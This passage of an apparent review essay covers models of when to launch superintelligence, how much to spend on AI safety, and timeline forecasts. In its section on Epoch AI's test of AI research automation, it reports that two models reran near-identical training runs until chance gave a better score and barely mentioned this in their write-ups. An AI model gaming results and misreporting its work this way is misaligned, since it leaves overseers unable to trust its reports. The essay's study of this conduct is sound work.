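Bostrom then adds three refinements. The waits below assume that research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
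| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years count for less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years of life moves the best launch date later because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years people could expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 they could expect without superintelligence are worth about 18, so success less than doubles the value of the life they already expect. The risk at which launching now is no better than never launching drops from 97 to 44 per cent. The effect is greatest when safety research is slow. With a starting risk of 80 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 14 years to 76.

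The better life would be after the launch, the sooner people should launch, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50 per cent risk should wait about three and a half years under the assumptions in the table, because they must survive the launch to enjoy it. If the gain in quality is large, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait rather than lengthen it, because impatient people dislike putting off the better life. If life after the launch is twice as good, for example, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the wait at a 50 per cent risk from 7.7 years to 5.7.

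The last refinement moves the launch date later again. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests they value each extra year less than the one before. Bostrom raises the total of discounted, quality-weighted years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling the total then makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, which is not enough to justify a 50% chance of immediate death.

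The risk at launch is high even after the recommended wait. Someone who starts from a 50 per cent risk and waits the recommended 8.4 years launches with a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. If safety research removes only 1 per cent of the risk a year, the chance at launch is 48 per cent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that these calculations describe what people want. He imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He thinks they would find the question absurd, and would not answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. This is a guess about an imaginary survey, but the evidence on the other side is also weak. The health economists' estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has shown that the same curve holds for a life of many centuries.

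In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who must choose how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose AI would make everyone about 1,000 times richer, which is ten doublings of income. If each doubling adds a fifth to the present value of a year of life, life becomes three times as good, and a single gamble on that outcome breaks even at a 67 per cent risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, life becomes 1.4 times as good and the break-even risk is 29 per cent. Wealth alone may therefore be a poor reason to gamble. Jones found that planners could accept a much larger total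 risk if AI also reduced mortality. So the person-affecting case for speed depends mainly on medicine, and someone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life should accept far less risk. (How much to spend on reducing the risk is a separate question, which Jones took up in 2025.)

### A short pause once the system exists

So far safety research has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first 1.3 years cut it to 26 per cent. The next five years, at 5 per cent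 a year, cut it only to 20 per cent.

The best pause is therefore often 1.3 years or less. For a system that is ten years away, with research removing 5 per cent of the risk a year until then, the best pause is about four months if the risk of launching today would be 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it would be 50 or 80 per cent. For a system that already exists and has a risk of 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

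In Bostrom's model, people can also choose how quickly to reach this stage. In the ten-year scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best plan is to build the system at once and still pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by a decade. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The case for the swift part is weaker than it looks. I calculate from his figures that skipping those ten years raises the risk at launch from about 16 per cent to 26 per cent.

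At the present death rate, about 620 million people would die during a decade of waiting, but the later launch would be less risky for the survivors. In total, waiting would lead to about 1.8 billion expected deaths, compared with about 2.1 billion for launching sooner. Launching sooner still does better in the model because the model uses a higher death rate, applies discounting, and counts the benefit of a better life starting earlier.

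A donor also could not easily change the pace. Bostrom thinks that technical difficulty and intense competition largely determine when developers reach this stage, whereas the pause may depend more on deliberate choice. He also expects a small change in the length of the pause to matter more than an equal change in the date of arrival. Both points favour spending on the ability to pause rather than on speed. But he assumes the burst of safety progress, and without it a late pause would lose its special value.

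Safety tests would help people decide how long the pause should last. Bostrom supposes that a new system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. One failure raises the probability that the initial risk was 80 per cent or above from 43 to 78 per cent. The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, because a system with either risk usually passes.

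When tests are available, the best plan is to let their results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. In a scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. In another, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Testing never increases overall expected utility by more than 4 per cent, partly, according to Bostrom, because he modelled the tests as infrequent and insensitive. Better tests would be worth more, but only if the people in charge were willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

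They would also need to be able to delay. A developer with a lead could use it to take extra precautions, and Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is often best in his model. A longer pause would probably require an agreement between rivals, perhaps with inspectors to check that the largest AI data centres were idle. Donors could fund work on such inspections before they are needed.

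A badly designed pause could make things worse. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, ending the pause might cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI ability. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which on Bostrom's assumptions would deprive everyone now alive of their chance of a much longer life.

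### Medicine that makes waiting cheaper

Waiting for safety is easier to justify if fewer people die each year. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They might then sensibly delay the launch by 50 years, because they would be less likely to die during that time than during a ten-year wait now.

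His tables include a more extreme case, in which mortality before the launch falls to the level he expects afterwards. If the system already exists and its risk is 80 per cent, the best pause rises from 6.3 years to 18 at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and reaches 34 years at a rate of 1.5 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the best pause rises only from about four months to five. Medical progress therefore lengthens the best pause most when superintelligence is very dangerous and people care about distant years. If weaker AI systems instead doubled the death rate, perhaps by spreading biological weapons, the 6.3-year pause would shrink to 2.6 years.

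Several readers complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. This is a serious gap, since a good chance of one within 20 years would weaken the case for speed. When a reader suggested freezing the dead for later revival, Bostrom agreed that progress in this or in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait before launch. He noted that progress on ageing had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might accelerate it. For a donor who wants more time for safety work, ageing research is an unusual investment because it helps people even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. But it has to work before the launch, so it is worth much less to someone who expects superintelligence in three years.

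### The old, the sick and the question of consent

The best launch date varies from person to person. Under the basic formula, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, someone with five years left to live should want to launch now, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from an early launch.

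Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that their view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from it. People in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The argument weakens if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. The young would then have the most to lose, and the best date would be considerably later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

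Haggstrom objects that the paper does not mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. A reader similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that an analysis could inform it. He also doubted that the real decision would come from a fully legitimate process, and thought it useful to know which decision to push for.

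That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. When people with 60 years left to live and people with five want different things, a calculation of average life expectancy cannot settle who should decide.

### Adding some concern for future generations

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only existing people, a restriction Haggstrom calls a "deniability clause". If critics called the recommendations reckless, Bostrom could reply that they were not his own and merely followed from a person-affecting view. In a discussion beneath the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse that view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth studying separately. Other readers replied that existing people care whether humanity survives, so even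 a model of their interests should include that concern.

A small amount of concern for later generations makes a large difference. One reader suggested a case in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, people could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

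Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, takes humanity's survival as the only goal. Waiting makes a launch safer, but each year also brings some chance that another disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, will end civilisation first. Binder's rule is to wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes. If that hazard is a constant *h* and the risk of launching falls at rate *r*, the time to launch is when the risk reaches:

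*h*/(*h* + *r*)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with the hazard of extinction in place of the hazard that an individual dies. Binder's example has a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, which gives a launch-risk threshold of about 1 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, humanity would wait about 38 years. The waiting times in the two models differ by decades mainly because an individual's annual risk of death is far higher than humanity's annual risk of extinction.

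Neither model includes outcomes worse than death. Binder leaves them out for simplicity. Several of Bostrom's readers worried that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would favour a longer wait if more time made them less likely.

Binder also found that safety research could backfire. A government that fears its own destruction faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, so it will accept more risk. If it puts that hazard at 1 per cent a year, it will launch once the risk of launching falls below about 9 per cent. A safety technique that cuts the risk from 12 per cent to 8 would prompt it to launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is near 1 per cent. A donor who pays for such a technique therefore has a reason to pay for inspections and agreements too, so that governments do not launch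 as soon as the risk is low enough for them.

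## Economic models of how much to spend and when

Bostrom's and Binder's models take the pace of safety research as given. Economists have asked what speeding it up would be worth. They study what share of its income a society should spend on reducing AI risk, and how quickly a funder should spend a fixed sum. Both answers depend on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

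### The price of a small risk of death

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one person would live who would otherwise have died. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys, from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

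Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American's yearly output of about $85,000. In his 2024 paper he asked how much risk to accept in return for growth, but here he assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. Since the $100,000 protects decades of life, he suggests that people facing the danger within 10 to 20 years might reasonably pay 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year. Applying such values to large risks is uncertain, because the surveys and wage studies behind them mostly concern risks about a hundred times smaller.

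Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. People could also see infections fall when they stayed at home, whereas those who pay for AI safety research get no such signal.

In Jones's model, people spend a share *s* of their income on safety for ten years, after which a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. The best share satisfies:

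*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their consumption. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He then varies one assumption at a time.

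| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% |

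Better research can lower the best budget as well as raise it, because very effective research soon removes most of the removable risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with random inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch comes from *V*, which Jones calculates in the March 2025 version of the paper by dividing $10 million by one year's consumption, $56,000, to get about 180. Because the spending lasts ten years, he should divide by ten years' consumption, which gives about 18.

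With that correction, the best spending at the baseline is zero. The 15.8 per cent figure is right for a risk of 10 per cent, and the 8.3 per cent figure for a risk of 5 per cent. Those two risks were the median answers, depending on the wording of the question, in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. His case for heavy spending therefore holds for someone as worried as the typical respondent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent needs another reason to spend, such as concern for future generations, which on Jones's assumptions would justify about 5 per cent of GDP.

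Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if it is as low as the AI scientist Yann LeCun believes. But this figure is the value of guaranteed safety, which no research programme can offer.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

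Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year US government programme that would fund protective equipment, vaccines, monitoring of waterways and sewage for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, with most of the money going to pandemic prevention and at most about $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

Shulman and Thornley assume the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits are more than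 20 times the cost on assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points.

To defend the 0.1 points, they imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their most cautious figures, it would break even at about one in 1,600. That threshold is low, but there is no record to show whether the programme would meet it. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures are likely to cost.

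Longtermism plays a limited part in this argument. Shulman and Thornley think that a government which treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because safety measures overlap. If safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve a 1 per cent risk, whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other removes only a quarter of a point.

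They think longtermists could help persuade citizens to pay for projects that would mostly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

A programme that is good value for a government may be poor value for a donor. On the 0.1-point assumption, the programme saves an expected five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, about 20 times the cost of saving one with bednets. A donor who cares only about people now alive would therefore do better to buy bednets and spend, at most, a little on persuading the government to fund the programme.

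Much of the disagreement about budgets comes from different guesses about how much spending reduces risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers AI risk by one in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure for the same amount, across all their measures together, is one in 400,000. Jones's baseline implies only about one in eight million for the first money spent. If each of 330 million American lives is valued at $10 million, $1 billion pays for itself when it cuts extinction risk by at least about one in 3.3 million. The first two estimates exceed that threshold and Jones's falls below it, but none of the three is based on a measurement.

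### Investing to give later

A funder who has set a budget could invest it and spend it later. The economist Philip Trammell makes the case for this "patient philanthropy" in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to about $131,000 in a century. Later trustees will also know more than today's donors. Two centuries ago, for example, donors knew nothing about germs. And because history is long, the present is unlikely to be the time when money matters most.

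War, fraud or trustees with other aims could destroy such a fund, and people in a richer world might need it less. Early transformative AI is a larger threat to the plan. If the yearly chance of its arrival is 5 per cent, the chance that it has not arrived after a century is 0.6 per cent. If money could do no good once it arrived, the $131,000 would have an expected value of about $780, less than the original gift.

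Trammell's formula gives the effect of this hazard on yearly spending. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, shows that a funder acting alone should spend this share of the remaining money each year:

[*δ* + *r*(*γ* − 1)]/*γ*

Here *r* is the interest rate, *δ* is the discount rate, and *γ* measures how fast the returns to spending diminish. A patient donor can set *δ* equal to the yearly chance that the money is lost or becomes useless. If *γ* is 1, so that every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, the donor should spend a share *δ* of the fund each year. A fund with a 0.5 per cent yearly hazard from war and fraud would pay out 0.5 per cent a year, and adding a 5 per cent hazard from AI would raise this to 5.5 per cent. If returns diminish faster, with *γ* at 2 and interest at 5 per cent, the fund would pay out 2.75 per cent without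 the AI hazard and 5.25 per cent with it. The prospect of AI then matters less, because a sensible donor would already be spending faster without it.

When a donor should spend also depends on other funders. In the simplest case that Trammell studies, impatient funders pay for everything at first and patient ones take over later. A donor who expects AI to arrive late could likewise save while those who expect it soon pay for this year's research.

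### A spending schedule for AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Their event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI. One funder controls all the money for AI safety and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Savings earn interest. Research and influence build up but also fade, and influence loses half its value in under three years. Together they determine how prepared the world is. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises:

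*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *e*<sup>−*dt*</sup> d*t*

In this formula *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well given how prepared the world is by then, and *d* is a discount rate of 2 per cent, which mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, so the first preparations achieve little, later ones achieve much more, and then the gains level off.

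The table gives the best average spending for 2022 to 2030 as a share of the fund each year. Ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A hard problem warrants the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far off. A funder with decades can let the money grow until it is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years is too short for that. Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away, which falls between the first two columns as they stood in 2022 and suggests spending 12 to 30 per cent a year on a problem of medium difficulty.

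How much a funder loses from a bad schedule also varies. For a medium problem and a 2030 median, the best schedule does 39 per cent better than spending a steady 4 per cent a year. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, it does less than 2 per cent better.

When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. A simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives at most 5 per cent, even with an aggressive timeline. Both results are close to what Trammell's formula gives for a 5 per cent hazard. But the agreement is weak evidence, because all three depend on guesses about interest rates, arrival dates and diminishing returns.

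Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". He assumed, for example, that doubling yearly spending on research produces 23 per cent more research. He based the size of the fund on $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, but more than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. The loss shows that money a donor saves and invests can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI.

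### Saving because AI is near

In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson draw the opposite conclusion from a near arrival date. They think investors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money. Philanthropists could then spend most of the money while AI is rapidly improving, when they could buy research done by AI without finding and training people.

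Suppose a fund grows 20-fold and there is an even chance of being able to use the money later. If each dollar then does a third as much good as it would now, saving does about 3.3 times as much expected good as spending now (20 × 0.5 × 1/3). If each dollar does less than a tenth as much good, spending now is better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects something like the second case. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he argues that by the time the savings would be used, people will either have lost or have plenty of funding, and the best opportunities to change the outcome will have passed. He adds that investing in AI may speed up the problem.

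Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that gifts made now create more opportunities for giving in one to five years, because someone has to found the organisations that could later use large sums. MacAskill partly agrees, since he thinks the best use of money may be preparing to spend much more at the crucial time.

New donors also weaken the case for saving. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes an estimate that wealth from AI may soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. If some of this money goes to AI safety, a dollar given before it arrives will probably achieve more than one given afterwards.

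Cook and Corlouer's model includes a case of late spending, in which the funder has a clear warning six months before AGI and can spend a tenth of the fund in that time. This improved the result by 36 per cent. But Cook has since written that Trammell found a problem with this part of the model, and that he has not recalculated the results. He guesses that saved capital will most likely be useless and that donors should therefore give faster.

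### Which arrival date to prepare for

Funders can also choose whether the money they spend this year supports work suited to an early or a late arrival of AI. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares preparing for AI within 20 years with preparing for AI 20 to 70 years away. He assumes that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a total of 100 researcher-years as on one that will receive 1,000. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety.

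The value of work on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is the product of three ratios: how likely the two cases are, how useful present work is in each, and how much work the late case will receive compared with the early one. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians give:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

In one version of Cotton-Barratt's model, work aimed at an early arrival of AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, although early arrival was much less likely. In another version, present work attracts more workers, whose numbers keep growing until AI arrives. That made work aimed at a late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at an early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two.

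His colleagues disagreed so widely that multiplying the lowest answers for the three ratios gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Someone who now thinks the two cases are equally likely, but keeps the other medians, should value work on early arrival 15 times as highly in the basic model and three times as highly in the model with growth. But the field is now larger, so the early case may no longer be as neglected as those medians imply.

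Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some work that is useful mainly if AI comes late still has to start now. Its example is building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which will probably take a long time. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most useful if AI comes soon.

### The productivity of safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines what happens when a regulator doesn't know how much safety research achieves. In its scenario, which uses judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an AI company must keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish no more than a year late. Safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research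 takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and no policy could meet both requirements.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that computing power taken from customers for safety research should be used mostly at the start of those months. What is learned early protects every later model, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. In one scenario, giving up 11.5 per cent of the services customers would receive during the dangerous period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent.

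Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be valuable. In the first of Gan's models, a rule designed to work even if this research is unproductive costs customers 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If measurements confirmed the productivity Gan assumes, the cheapest rule would cost them only 4.1 per cent.

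## Forecasts, market prices and planning under uncertain timelines

Every spending schedule in the last section depends on a probability for each arrival date. These probabilities are mostly guesses by people who study AI. Bond markets are another source of evidence, since investors who expect the world to be transformed should demand different interest rates on long-term loans.

### What the forecasters predict

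Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. He compares his forecast with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of early dates and an author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2050.

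Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects a more modest milestone sooner. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate for minimal AGI, which he defines as a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for a much harder milestone from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

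| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2026 | Median 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and is doubling the pace of technological progress | 2026 | Median 2038 |
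| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

Legg and the panel could both be right, because a system that matches typical people might still fall short of the best tax lawyers or film editors for years. The date of a milestone that covers every occupation depends on the occupation that takes AI longest to master.

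The panel also gave its dates on the assumption that the event happens this century. If an expert puts the chance of that at 80 per cent, a median of 2050 means only a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the expert's unconditional median is later. The panel answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026, and Legg answered after them. He also helps to run a company that is trying to build the system, which gives him better information and a stake in the answer.

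According to Ord, the average expected wait for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. Someone with "long timelines" used to see no sign of AGI arriving within 30 years, but may now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Kokotajlo's median forecast, once 2027, has moved later. When well-informed people change their forecasts by decades, a narrow range of dates is hard to defend, and Ord concludes that everyone should hold a broad one.

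### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

An acceleration in AI research would be a reason to move these dates earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking for one at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range for the true figure is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

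AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI use accounts for 80 per cent of it. If so, research without AI would move at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as that.

Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If AI makes 44 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the company as a whole works 1.7 times as fast.

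Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the acceleration also has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

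Epoch AI, a research group, has also tested what AI can do without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips. Each model had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong one that people had recently published and neither model had seen. In the published technique, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

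Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups contained little or no mention of this.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the published technique, scored highest but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 failed to match the original even when given the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing an idea as well as coming up with one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar view from two case studies. But Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they expect rapid improvement.

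METR measured a company whose researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, while Epoch AI measured AI working on its own. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's pace even if it never produces a good idea. Epoch AI's result does make it less likely that people are already unnecessary.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 argument requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, many times in a row. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress may also stall on whichever part of the work resists automation. And in games such as chess and Go, exponential growth in computing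 power has brought only roughly linear gains in skill.

Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each successive improvement needs twice as much research as the last, the second takes 16 months and the third 21, so progress slows even as the machines get better. If each needs only 1.2 times as much, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. The times then shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many improvements fit into five years.

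METR's finding counts against a strong version of Thorstad's view, in which harder problems would already have absorbed any help from AI. METR also saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the investigation and is not confident. But a single doubling is also consistent with Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI did half of the work instantly and none of the other half, research would double in speed and then get no faster. Epoch AI's test suggests that inventing new methods could be part of that other half.

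Neither study measured how much harder each improvement is than the one before, which is the quantity that would settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill, also of Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better data.

Ord published his forecast before METR's report. Someone who thought 12 years of work remained at the old pace, and who now expects the doubled pace to last, would move the date from 2038 to 2032. That change is probably too large for Ord, because his 12 years already allow for some acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

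### What interest rates imply

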